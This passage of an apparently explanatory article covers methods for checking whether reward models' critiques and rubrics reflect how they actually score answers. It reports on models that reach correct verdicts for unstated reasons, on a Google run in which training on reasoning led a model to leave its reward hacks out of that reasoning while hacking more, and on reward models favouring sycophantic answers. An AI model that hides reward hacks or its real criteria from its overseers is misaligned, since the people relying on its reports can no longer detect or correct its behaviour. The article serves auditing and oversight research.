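A more direct test requires no retraining. The developer has the finished model score an answer with its own critique, with a different critique, and with none. If the score is the same each time, the critique doesn't affect it. If the reward model states which answer is better instead of giving a score, the developer inserts the replacement critique and measures the probability that the model then picks a given answer.

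The test becomes more useful with an edited pair, because it can then show how an attribute reaches the score. As an invented example, take a plain answer and a padded version of it. The model's critique of the plain answer is "Correct but brief", and its critique of the padded one is "Correct and thorough". The developer scores every combination:

| | With "Correct but brief" | With "Correct and thorough" | With no critique |
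|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Padded answer | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

In normal use each answer comes with its own critique, so padding raises the score from 2.0 to 3.5. To split this rise of 1.5 points, the developer first pads the answer but keeps the old critique. The score goes up by 0.9, and that part of the effect bypasses the text. Switching to the new critique adds the other 0.6, which passes through the text. With $y_0$ and $c_0$ for the plain answer and its critique, and $y_1$ and $c_1$ for the padded answer and its critique:

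$$r(y_1, c_1) - r(y_0, c_0) = \underbrace{r(y_1, c_0) - r(y_0, c_0)}_{\text{bypasses the text: } 0.9} + \underbrace{r(y_1, c_1) - r(y_1, c_0)}_{\text{through the text: } 0.6}$$

The split depends on which change comes first. If the developer switches the critique first and then pads the answer, 0.4 points of the effect pass through the critique and 1.1 bypass it. Averaging the two orders gives 0.5 and 1.0, so about a third of the effect of padding passes through the critique. Someone mining the critiques would correctly find that this model praises padded answers as thorough. But replacing "thorough" with neutral wording in every critique would still leave about two-thirds of the preference for padding.

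The last column needs some caution, because a model that has always scored with a critique may score oddly without one. Here both scores drop by 0.3, but the gap between the answers is still 0.9, which agrees with the first estimate.

Replacement critiques have a similar problem. A critique of some other answer may discuss a paragraph that isn't there, and a critique by another model may be in an unfamiliar style, which the Critique-out-Loud ablation suggests can hurt a reward head's performance. It is safer for the developer to sample twenty critiques of the same answer from the reward model itself, then compare the scores that follow the most and least favourable ones.

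Even if the score depends on the critique's text, it may depend on the tone rather than the reasons. To check, the developer can replace "thorough" with "accurate" and keep the tone just as warm. If the score doesn't change, the model is responding to praise in general, and the attributes it cites are weak evidence of its preferences.

A critique can also produce the score and still be unfaithful. Suppose padding an answer makes the model more likely to write "more accurate" in its critique, and those words raise the score. Padding then affects the score entirely through the critique, but the critique never mentions it. Swapping critiques would show that the score depends on them, but only editing the answer would reveal the effect of padding.

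### Cutting, corrupting and reordering the text

Researchers developed most tests of this kind for reasoning in general, where a model writes a chain of thought (its working, in words) before answering a question. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, review several of them. Each can be adapted to critiques:

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Version for a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Remove the later steps | Ask for the verdict after the first sentence |
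| Adding mistakes | Insert an error | Change "both dates are right" to "the second date is wrong" |
| Filler tokens | Replace the text with meaningless tokens | Replace the critique with a row of dots |
| Indirect effect | Substitute reasoning for a different answer | Substitute a critique that favours B for one that favours A |

Early answering can also test whether the verdict is fixed before the critique begins. The developer asks for a verdict with no critique, then after one sentence, then after two, and so on. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the verdict without a critique matches the final one 920 times. The critique then reversed the initial verdict at most 80 times. It may still have mattered in the other 920, because a different critique might have overturned the verdict. The developer can test this by substituting opposing critiques in those cases. Another test is to look for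 an early verdict in the model's internal activations.

Yu and colleagues object that deleting steps or inserting errors changes the information in the text. If a wrong date in the reasoning changes the answer, the model may simply have reacted to the new false information. That doesn't show that the original reasoning had produced the original answer. Their alternative is to shuffle the steps, which they separate at line breaks, and leave the wording of each step alone. They then measure how much less likely the original answer becomes:

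$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original reasoning $s$, and the $\tilde{s}^{(j)}$ are $M$ shuffled versions of $s$. If $F$ is 0.7, shuffling the reasoning roughly halves the typical probability of an answer token.

A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on two kinds of puzzle with this measure as an extra reward. It then solved 46.8 percent of puzzles of five other kinds, compared with 41.8 percent for a model rewarded only for correct answers. When a planted hint changed its answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 34.0 percent of the time, compared with 20.2 percent for the best of the comparison methods.

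Shuffling the steps is a better test for a derivation, where step four depends on the result of step three, than for a critique. "Covers both exceptions" and "runs long" mean the same in either order, so a verdict based entirely on those two remarks could stay the same after shuffling. A low $F$ would then wrongly suggest that the critique did not affect the verdict. $F$ is also computed with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it measures how much the order of the steps matters to that copy, which may differ from how the trained model uses its own reasoning. For critiques, substituting an opposing text is probably the better test.

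Some evidence from judges and reward models themselves supports the same conclusion as this work, though less directly. For instance, the Claude judges that followed a planted expert note often wrote the correct conclusion and then returned the opposite verdict.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar gap when training generative reward models. When they rewarded a model only for good reasons, not for correct verdicts, its verdicts began to contradict its reasoning. So a generative reward model can write its critique first and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from it. The training was unusual, and the researchers mention this result only briefly, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary reward models.

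There is also some evidence that better critiques lead to better verdicts. *EnGRICH* trains a model by having it sample several critiques of a pair of answers. If all of them end in the wrong verdict, the model gets one back with a list of points it missed or misstated, but without the correct verdict, and tries again. Training then uses the new attempt if its verdict is right. A Gemma reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 59.9 percent with this step and 55.7 percent without it. The second attempts were therefore useful for training, but the list of points could have influenced the verdict directly rather than by improving the critique. Some retries would also succeed by luck, since there are only two answers to choose from.

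### How correct verdicts reward poor critiques

Luck also explains why a reward model can learn to write bad critiques while its verdicts improve. Wang, Wang and colleagues compare judging with mathematics, where a model rarely gets a difficult problem right through invalid working because there are so many wrong answers it could reach instead. On a set of 500 maths problems, they found almost no correct answers reached that way. But a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time.

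Training reinforces critiques that reach the correct verdict for poor reasons along with the good ones. Suppose a model writes eight critiques of the same pair, and five end in the correct verdict. Two of those five identify a factual error in the losing answer, and the other three praise the winner's formatting. If a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.625. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each reward with the group's average, so all five correct critiques have the same advantage of 0.375, and training makes both kinds more likely.

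Wang, Liu and colleagues observed this kind of decline when they trained with this reward. Their model increasingly gave broad reasons, such as one answer being "more detailed", or claimed that some code contained a logical error without locating it. They think the model stopped checking carefully because easier cues earned nearly the same reward.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether another language model could assess critiques directly, using 49 that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels only 49 percent of the time. When it instead compared each critique's main arguments with those in a human critique of the same pair, agreement rose to 86 percent. The sample is small, but the large gap explains why recent methods use human critiques as a reference.

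### MetaJudge and rationale consistency

Wang, Liu and colleagues use MetaJudge's checklists of human reasons to measure how many of those reasons a model finds. The model lists its own reasons in order of importance, and a second language model matches them with the human ones. Each of the model's reasons can match at most one human reason, which stops it from covering the whole list with a single broad remark. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons recovered:

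$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

Here $S^{(k)}$ is the total matching score for comparison $k$, and $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons on its checklist. The choice of second model hardly affected the matching, as scores from Qwen-Plus, a fairly weak model, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger one, were almost perfectly correlated.

One comparison involved short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human experts preferred answer B to answer A, as did OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The experts gave four reasons: A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B failed to mention playing in advance. o3 checked the length, noticed the missing name and identified three of the four reasons. o3-mini identified none of them, and instead credited B for its emoji and for a heading that described the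 ads as "Under 100 Characters".

Across the whole benchmark, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which model's critiques are worth collecting. Even the best of the 19 models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested recovered only about 40 percent of the human reasons.

The researchers call cases like o3-mini's "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the phrase normally refers to a model that behaves as its developers want during training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. The researchers use it to mean only that a model gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which requires no hidden goal or intention to deceive.

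To discourage this, they multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons, which was higher when the reasons that matched human ones came early in the list. In the example of eight critiques, suppose the two that identify the factual error score 0.6 for their reasons and the three about formatting score 0. The average reward is now 0.15. The two that identify the error are 0.45 above it. The three about formatting are 0.15 below it, so they become less likely even though their verdicts were right.

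Rationale consistency rose from 25 to 37 percent with this reward but fell to 21 percent with the reward for verdicts alone. One-sided praise, which the verdict-only reward had made common, nearly disappeared. Little of the improvement carried over to creative writing, where consistency rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 percent.

*EnGRICH* applies the idea to pairs without human critiques. It trains one component on 12,000 human critiques to write a rubric for any pair, and uses these rubrics to assess critiques of another 48,000 pairs that have only a preference label. A second component marks each point on the rubric as covered, missing or misstated, and a correct verdict earns a larger reward when its critique covers more points correctly. On one test set, 17.1 percent of the trained Gemma model's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8 percent without the reward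 for critiques.

### Why human-like reasons may not be the real ones

Both methods measure plausibility. *EnGRICH*'s test counts a critique as unreliable if its main arguments agree too little with a human critique, and rationale consistency measures agreement by definition. Neither method tests whether changing an answer or a critique changes the verdict.

Two reward models could write the same critiques, listing the factual errors that human experts would point out, but reach their verdicts differently. One might base its verdicts on those errors, while the other ignores them and picks the longer answer, which happens to be the better one in most of the test pairs. Both would have the same rationale consistency, and mining their critiques would produce the same list of preferences. Padding the answers or swapping the critiques would distinguish the two models.

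Faithful critiques can also score poorly on these measures. If a model picks an answer because it is longer and writes "I prefer A because it is longer", its critique is faithful. But no expert gave length as a reason, so the critique matches nothing on the checklist. It would receive zero under Wang, Liu and colleagues' combined reward, even with a correct verdict. To avoid this, a model can learn to judge by the experts' criteria, or it can keep judging by length and learn to write about errors.

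There is evidence that training changed more than the wording of the critiques. On RM-Bench, which includes pairs designed to expose style biases, the larger of the two models was right 87.1 percent of the time, compared with 84.9 percent after verdict-only training. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, the figures were 82.0 and 75.7 percent. Language models trained against the larger model also produced better creative writing. None of these results should have improved if only the wording had changed. But they don't show that the critiques became more faithful, because a model can become more accurate and still leave its remaining biases out of its critiques.

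In *EnGRICH*, two other language models used the critiques to revise the answers, and the answers improved more than they did with critiques from models trained in other ways. The critiques therefore contained useful information about the answers, but the reward model could still have produced its scores without using that information.

### Penalising what a model writes

Training a reward model to stop giving bad reasons in its critiques may hide those reasons without removing their effect on the score. Google saw a similar problem in a model that was solving tasks, not a reward model. In one run, Google trained directly on the model's written reasoning, and the reasoning increasingly left out the model's reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly.

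Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The model left 11.2 percent of its hacks out of its reasoning at the start of training and 36.4 percent by the end.

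If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who tracked only hack-related language would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, this language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

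The same could happen with critiques. Suppose an audit finds that a reward model cites length in favour of the winner in 30 percent of its critiques, and the developer trains it with a penalty that cuts the rate to 4 percent. If padding still adds 0.4 points to an answer's score, the model has only stopped writing about its preference, and the next audit of its critiques will miss it. The training in MetaJudge and *EnGRICH* rewards good reasons instead of penalising bad ones, but it also gives the model less reward for admitting a bias than for citing a respectable reason. Critiques from a model trained this way are weaker evidence about its biases than their quality suggests.

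Correcting the verdicts is safer. A developer can train the model on pairs in which a padded answer loses to a plain one, without rewarding or penalizing what the critique contains.

If a reward model reasons privately before writing a critique, penalising it for mentioning a bias in the critique could remove the evidence from its reasoning as well. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on early experiments in toy environments, describes models that were penalised for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output. They stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, although the penalty applied only to the output. After any training of this kind, the developer should measure the bias with edited pairs, because a lower mention rate no longer indicates a weaker preference.

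## Criteria inferred from the scores

A developer can also infer from the scores alone which attributes a reward model favours. They describe many answers by their attributes, then look for the weights that best predict which answers score higher. This works for scalar models, which write no critiques, and for models whose training has made their critiques sound better than they are. Because the weights come from correlations, an attribute may get a high weight only because it often appears with one the model rewards.

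### People's stated and fitted weights

Psychologists have long compared the reasons people give for their choices with the reasons inferred from those choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In some of the experiments, people did not know that something had influenced their responses.

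Later studies measured the size of this gap. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had 191 people make 14 choices between hypothetical high schools that differed in seven attributes, such as graduation rate and parents' ratings. They then reported what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. These stated weights had an average correlation of 0.52 with weights estimated from the choices. Simulated people who knew their weights perfectly reached only 0.79, because the estimates are noisy. Across the researchers' four studies, the average correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.54.

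People reported their own criteria more accurately in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, described by nine attributes. The weights participants stated and the weights fitted to their choices had an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages fell only to 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The researchers also fitted simple rules of thumb, because only 40 percent of people weighed up all the attributes the way older studies had assumed.

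The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation across attributes for each person, which can be high simply because most people have similar priorities. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation across people for each attribute, which can be high only if people know how their weights differ from other people's.

Morris and colleagues tested whether participants knew anything that their choices didn't reveal. They showed the choices to other people and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. These observers were less accurate than the participants. A developer could run a similar test by giving another language model the reward model's verdicts without its critiques and asking for a list of criteria. If the critiques match the fitted weights no better than that list does, they add little to what the verdicts already show.

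People can also overstate how many attributes they use. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The importance people said they gave each feature differed most from the importance estimated from their choices among those who answered most consistently, probably because they relied on few features but reported more as relevant. A reward model that mentions six attributes in every critique but uses only two to score would show the same pattern.

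### Fitting weights to verdicts

For each pair of answers, $d_k$ is +1 if answer A has more of attribute $k$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither clearly does. Logistic regression then finds the weights $w_k$ that best predict the verdicts:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\right)$$

The constant $b$ accounts for any tendency to pick A regardless of content. Suppose the fit gives correctness a weight of 1.5, completeness 0.8 and warmth 0.4, with $b = 0$. If A is more complete and warmer but B is more correct, the sum is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.3, and A has a 43 percent chance of winning.

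If the reward model is scalar, the developer can fit the difference in scores directly with ordinary linear regression. This makes better use of the data, because a lead of 3 points and a lead of 0.1 points would otherwise both count as one win.

A program can compute $d_k$ when the criterion is word count, but a person or a language model has to judge warmth or clarity, and the two may apply the same label differently. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how verbose 25 models were correlated at 0.87 with word count, while human ratings correlated at 0.44. A weight for "verbosity" based on such judges' labels would therefore be close to a weight for length, while one based on human labels might reflect needless words.

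### Shared descriptions, different winners

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted such weights for 21 LLM judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. For each pair, they picked an overall winner and, in separate calls, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including verbosity, hedging, sycophancy and factual accuracy. The attribute judgments are descriptions, not preferences, since an answer can contain more hedging without being better or worse for it. The researchers asked each attribute question with the two answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

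Judges often agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed on the winner. The main analysis leaves out two small models that picked the answer shown second about 80 percent of the time. Among the other 19, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9 percent of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9 percent when they chose different ones. For one request about home workouts, 8 judges preferred answer A and 11 preferred B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found A more insightful.

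The 85.9 percent agreement covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When the winners differed, only 22 percent of comparisons met this condition. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement falls to 69.5 percent. On a matched set of pairs, the judges agreed no more often on single readings of the attributes than on overall verdicts (76.5 percent against 76.7). So the judges usually agree on an attribute when each describes it consistently, but they describe many attributes inconsistently.

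How often judges agree also depends on the attribute. When judges picked different winners, they still agreed 96 percent of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 64 percent of the time on which was more factually accurate. Some of them therefore probably picked different winners because they disagreed about the facts.

The judges also differed in their priorities. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when the researchers fitted them separately on each half of the data, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. If all the judges had the same true weights, estimation error would have lowered that correlation only to about 0.94. The differences remained when the researchers replaced each judge's attribute judgments with the majority's, so they don't come only from disagreements about the attributes. On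 these shared judgments, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while the newer Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

The fitted weights predicted 82.2 percent of the judges' own verdicts. The remaining verdicts may reflect chance, attributes missing from the list, or priorities that change from prompt to prompt, which one fixed set of weights can't capture. When the researchers used the weights fitted to one model, Qwen3.5-27B, for all the judges, accuracy fell only to 79.9 percent. Quite different weights can therefore predict much the same verdicts, which is a reason not to read too much into any single weight.

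### Why mention rates can miss priorities

Models may write similar critiques but rank the answers differently. How often critiques mention an attribute doesn't show how much that attribute counts when it conflicts with another.

Take two invented reward models, P and Q, and 1,000 pairs in which A is always more insightful and B more specific. Both models cite both strengths in every critique, so every mention rate is 100 percent. P gives specificity a weight of 1.2 and insight 0.4, while Q has these the other way round:

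| | Weight on specificity | Weight on insight | Mention rate of each | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 0.4 | 100% | 69% |
| Q | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100% | 31% |

Lift, which relates each cited attribute to winning, distinguishes the two models. For P, it is 1.38 for specificity and 0.62 for insight. P rewards insight, but less than specificity, so the lift below 1 wrongly suggests that P penalizes insight. Fitting both weights together avoids this mistake if the data also include pairs with other combinations, such as pairs where one answer is both more specific and more insightful.

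The same problem affects methods that compare a model's reasons with human ones. A reward model could find every fault the experts found and still weigh those faults differently.

Real critiques may be more informative than this example, because a model might mention only the attributes it treats as decisive. Cao and colleagues asked for attribute judgments directly instead of analysing critiques, so their results show how mention rates could misrepresent what a model values, but not how often this happens.

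### Judges that depart from their rubrics

A list of criteria doesn't determine how a judge combines them. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) asked judges to rate language models' answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall, without telling them how to weight the criteria. With four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rated models' style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

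These correlations compare whole language models rather than individual answers, and a judge may rate an answer's style highly just because it likes the answer. Editing the answers gave more direct evidence. When the researchers had every answer from one model rewritten in a sarcastic tone, that model's score from GPT-4o mini fell by 96 percent. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by only 13 percent. Rewriting a whole answer is a bigger edit than changing one fact, but a wrong fact would leave most users worse off than a sarcastic tone would.

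Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used the same five criteria to measure how well judges' ratings explained their overall verdicts. They fitted each judge's verdicts to its five ratings, allowing for combinations of criteria, and calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained. The unexplained share was 26 percent for GPT-4o mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71 percent when the model reasoned first and around 90 percent when it did not.

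Those figures probably overstate how far the judges departed from the rubric. Under the prompt, the judges had to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge that followed it would change its weights from question to question, which a single formula can't capture. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract an answer. *JudgeProfile* used a separate call for each of 87 attributes, and its fit predicted 82 percent of the verdicts from what appears to be the same DeepSeek model. Accuracy and unexplained variation are different measures, but the result suggests that the model's verdicts are less arbitrary than the 90 percent implies.

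Cao and colleagues also tested adding a rubric to the judge's prompt. They identified the six attributes that best predicted a dataset's labels and told the judge to use them. Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels rose from 63.8 to 66.8 percent, but its fitted weights moved slightly further from those that best predicted the labels. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's prompt describes how the judge weighs the criteria.

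### ARGO's search for a rubric

Fitting weights requires a list of attributes, and someone has to write it. OpenAI's ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) instead searches for a whole rubric in plain language. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, used it on scalar reward models trained on human preferences. The idea is to find a rubric that makes an LLM judge reach the same verdicts as the reward model:

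$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{reward model}}(A \text{ beats } B),\; P_{\text{judge}}(A \text{ beats } B \mid \text{rubric})\big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the reward model gives A an 80 percent chance of winning. If the judge also gives A 80 percent, the divergence is 0. If it gives A 60 percent, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.09, and if it gives A 20 percent, it is 0.83. A rubric therefore scores only slightly worse when the judge using it picks the reward model's winner with less certainty, but much worse when the judge confidently picks the other one.

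The search repeats a loop of four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate rubrics, choosing its own criteria and scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and each rubric gets a score for how closely the judge matches the reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the ones that scored well.
4. The system reviews the attempts and rewrites the language model's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

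The judge never changes, so any improvement must come from the rubric. The reward depends only on agreement with the reward model's verdicts, so the language model doesn't need the reward model's reasons.

Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two reward models. One learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A), and the other from experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies (population B). The best rubrics were quite different:

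| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Main priorities | Relevance and concrete results, then accuracy | Exact instructions and accuracy |
| Tone | Warm or confident, affirms the user's view | Natural, without excessive validation |
| When facts are uncertain | Penalises refusing to guess | Penalises invented details |
| Length | Penalises long answers when a direct fix is clear | Prefers short answers with few extras |

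According to the rubric for population A, concrete results are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric also lists preferences for accepting the user's premise instead of questioning it, and for a confident tone that confirms the user's perspective. Sodhi and colleagues interpret this as mild sycophancy. They warn that training against this reward model could make a chatbot more flattering and more likely to give confident answers with errors that only a careful reader would notice. Population B's rubric lists almost the opposite preferences, but the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so differences between the people don't explain all of the contrast.

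The researchers also ran ARGO on a reward model for web pages, trained on people's judgments of how the pages looked. In the rubric, content, layout and typography ranked above whether the page worked. In one comparison, the reward model gave the higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons.

These rubrics describe the reward models only roughly. For population A, a judge using ARGO's rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76 percent of new pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A rubric could omit a preference that matters in a few percent of comparisons without changing that figure much. ARGO also produces one rubric for a whole domain, which is too coarse if the reward model applies different standards to legal documents and sales reports.

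The rubric also depends on the judge. If the judge already prefers long answers as much as the reward model does, adding "prefers long answers" wouldn't improve the match, so the rubric could omit a bias that the two models share. One remedy is to repeat the search with a judge from another family. Late in training, ARGO's rubrics for population B also lost most of their explicit weights, leaving the judge to combine the criteria, so they show which criteria matter but not exactly how much.

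Sodhi and colleagues don't report testing the listed biases by editing answers. The sycophancy finding is plausible and comes from the reward model's own verdicts, but it is a correlation. An answer that accepts the user's premise may also be more direct, and the reward model may be responding to the directness. Sodhi and colleagues also don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from the rubric and training against the edited version would remove the behaviour from a policy.

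### When "complete" and "long" go together

Suppose a reward model compares 1,000 pairs of answers. In 980 of them, the more complete answer is also the longer one, and it wins 75 percent of the time. In a logistic fit, a 75 percent chance corresponds to a total weight of 1.10. These 980 pairs therefore show only that the weights for "complete" and "long" add up to 1.10. The other 20 pairs, in which the more complete answer is shorter, depend on the difference between the two weights:

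| Weight on "complete" | Weight on "long" | Longer, more complete answer wins (980 pairs) | Shorter, more complete answer wins (20 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |
| 1.60 | −0.50 | 75% | 89% |

All four rows fit the 980 pairs equally well, but they describe different reward models. One ignores length, one responds only to length, and one penalizes it.

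The 20 remaining pairs are too few to show how much weight length gets. If the more complete answer wins 12 of them, or 60 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 39 to 78 percent. The weight on length could then be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.78, which would exceed the weight on completeness. Predictive accuracy hardly helps, since always picking the more complete answer is right 747 times and picking the longer one is right 743 times.

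When two attributes always occur together, statistical software still returns a single pair of weights. A common setting, which Cao and colleagues used, adds a small penalty for large weights. This penalty splits the weight evenly between the two attributes, because two weights of 0.55 incur a smaller penalty than one of 1.10. Other penalties tend to give all the weight to one attribute. Either result reflects the software setting as much as the reward model.

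A fit can produce the same weights twice and still assign them to the wrong criteria. Suppose the developer's list contains "complete" but not "long". Any effect of length will then be counted as an effect of completeness, and this will happen again on the other half of the data, where the two attributes go together just as often. The high reliability in *JudgeProfile* therefore shows that the weights are a stable summary of each judge's behaviour on those datasets, but not that each weighted criterion actually affects the judge's scores.

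The attributes on such lists often overlap. The 87 in *JudgeProfile* include detail level, depth, breadth, elaboration, informativeness and verbosity. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, the judges' ratings on most pairs of the five criteria correlated above 0.93, so the ratings were close to a single overall impression. A plain-language rubric has the same weakness, because ARGO could reach almost the same agreement with "rewards complete answers" as with "rewards long answers".

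The apparent direction of a preference can also depend on the dataset. Cao and colleagues found that choosing the more verbose answer matched the labels 79 percent of the time in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI, but only 27 percent of the time in a benchmark called PPE Best-of-K. A single weight fitted to labels from both would be an average that doesn't describe the preference in either dataset.

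More data of the same kind narrows the range slowly, because length and completeness would conflict in only 200 of 10,000 pairs. Looking for such pairs, or creating them by editing answers, is more efficient. The fit is useful for deciding which attributes are worth that effort.

### What no written list captures

Even a perfect fit covers only attributes that someone has put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much lists of such attributes leave out in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). They collected 2.8 million texts from software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, along with 317 million human judgments. The judgments came from real decisions, such as whether maintainers accepted a code change, whether a conference accepted a paper, and how many votes a story received.

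For each of 42 tasks, the researchers predicted these decisions in three ways:

- with programs that check measurable properties, such as whether code passes its tests,
- with those programs plus written criteria that a language model applies, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story,
- with a full model, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on the texts and the decisions themselves.

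The full model can learn patterns that nobody has described. The amount by which it beats the written criteria is the articulability gap. To compare tasks, the researchers used a measure called AUC, the probability that a method scores a successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they counted only what lies above that:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{written criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full model}} - 0.5}$$

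On votes for stories in Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria captured 57 percent of what was predictable (0.165 out of 0.292).

The gaps varied by field and by task:

| Field | Share of predictable preference that written criteria miss |
|---|---|
| Fiction and peer review | 34–39% overall |
| Software | 8–28%, depending on the task |
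| Mathematics | 8–26%, depending on the task |
| Journalism, law and policy | No more than about 15% overall |
| Humour | About 15% for votes on jokes |

The low figure for humour surprised the researchers, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to explain. The gaps were smallest for expert selections and largest for public votes. In fiction, written criteria predicted editors' best-of lists as well as the full model did.

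Longer or better-written lists of criteria would probably not have done much better. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that adding more would not raise it above 0.668. Across tasks, better prompts added at most 0.05 and better judges at most 0.031. Replacing the weighted sum of criteria with more flexible models didn't help.

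To estimate the value of criteria they had not found, they used capture-recapture, a method better known for estimating animal populations. If most of the criteria proposed in the latest round have come up before, few new ones probably remain. With $G$ as the improvement from the latest round and $\mu$ as the share of its proposals that were new, the value still to be found is at most about

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu}$$

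For instance, if a round added 0.004 to the AUC and a quarter of its proposals were new, all the undiscovered criteria together would add only about 0.0013. This estimate assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to be found first. That is reasonable for human taste but less so for a reward model, where an odd preference, such as one for triple spaces, may matter more than many of the criteria people propose early.

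The full model's advantage could also come from patterns unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. The researchers looked for such patterns and corrected for them. On the Reddit stories, correcting for up to 70 of them lowered the full model's AUC toward 0.73. At that AUC, the gap would be about 28 percent instead of 43, which is still substantial, but its size depends a lot on the corrections.

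Two annotators read texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the written criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. People can name these qualities but find it hard to say exactly when a text has them. For one prompt about a necromancer, the top text under the written criteria was a scene with plenty of dialogue and rising tension, while the top text under the full model was a quiet first-person account that scored well on voice. Each method ranked the other's top text around tenth out of 22.

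Spangher and colleagues studied human preferences and models trained on them, not the scores of existing reward models. Their full model resembles a scalar reward model in that both are language models trained on human choices, so reward models plausibly also learn preferences that no list of written criteria contains. To measure this directly, a developer would replace the human decisions with the reward model's scores and test how well written criteria predict them. The developer should leave out the step that removes features unrelated to quality, because those features are the biases an audit is meant to find.

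*Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that rubrics learned from as few as 70 examples match or beat fully trained reward models. But a rubric can perform as well as a reward model without having the same preferences. Two graders that are each right on 85 percent of pairs can disagree on up to 30 percent of them, which happens when they never make a mistake on the same pair. A rubric that is good enough to replace a reward model may therefore still be a poor description of what that model values.

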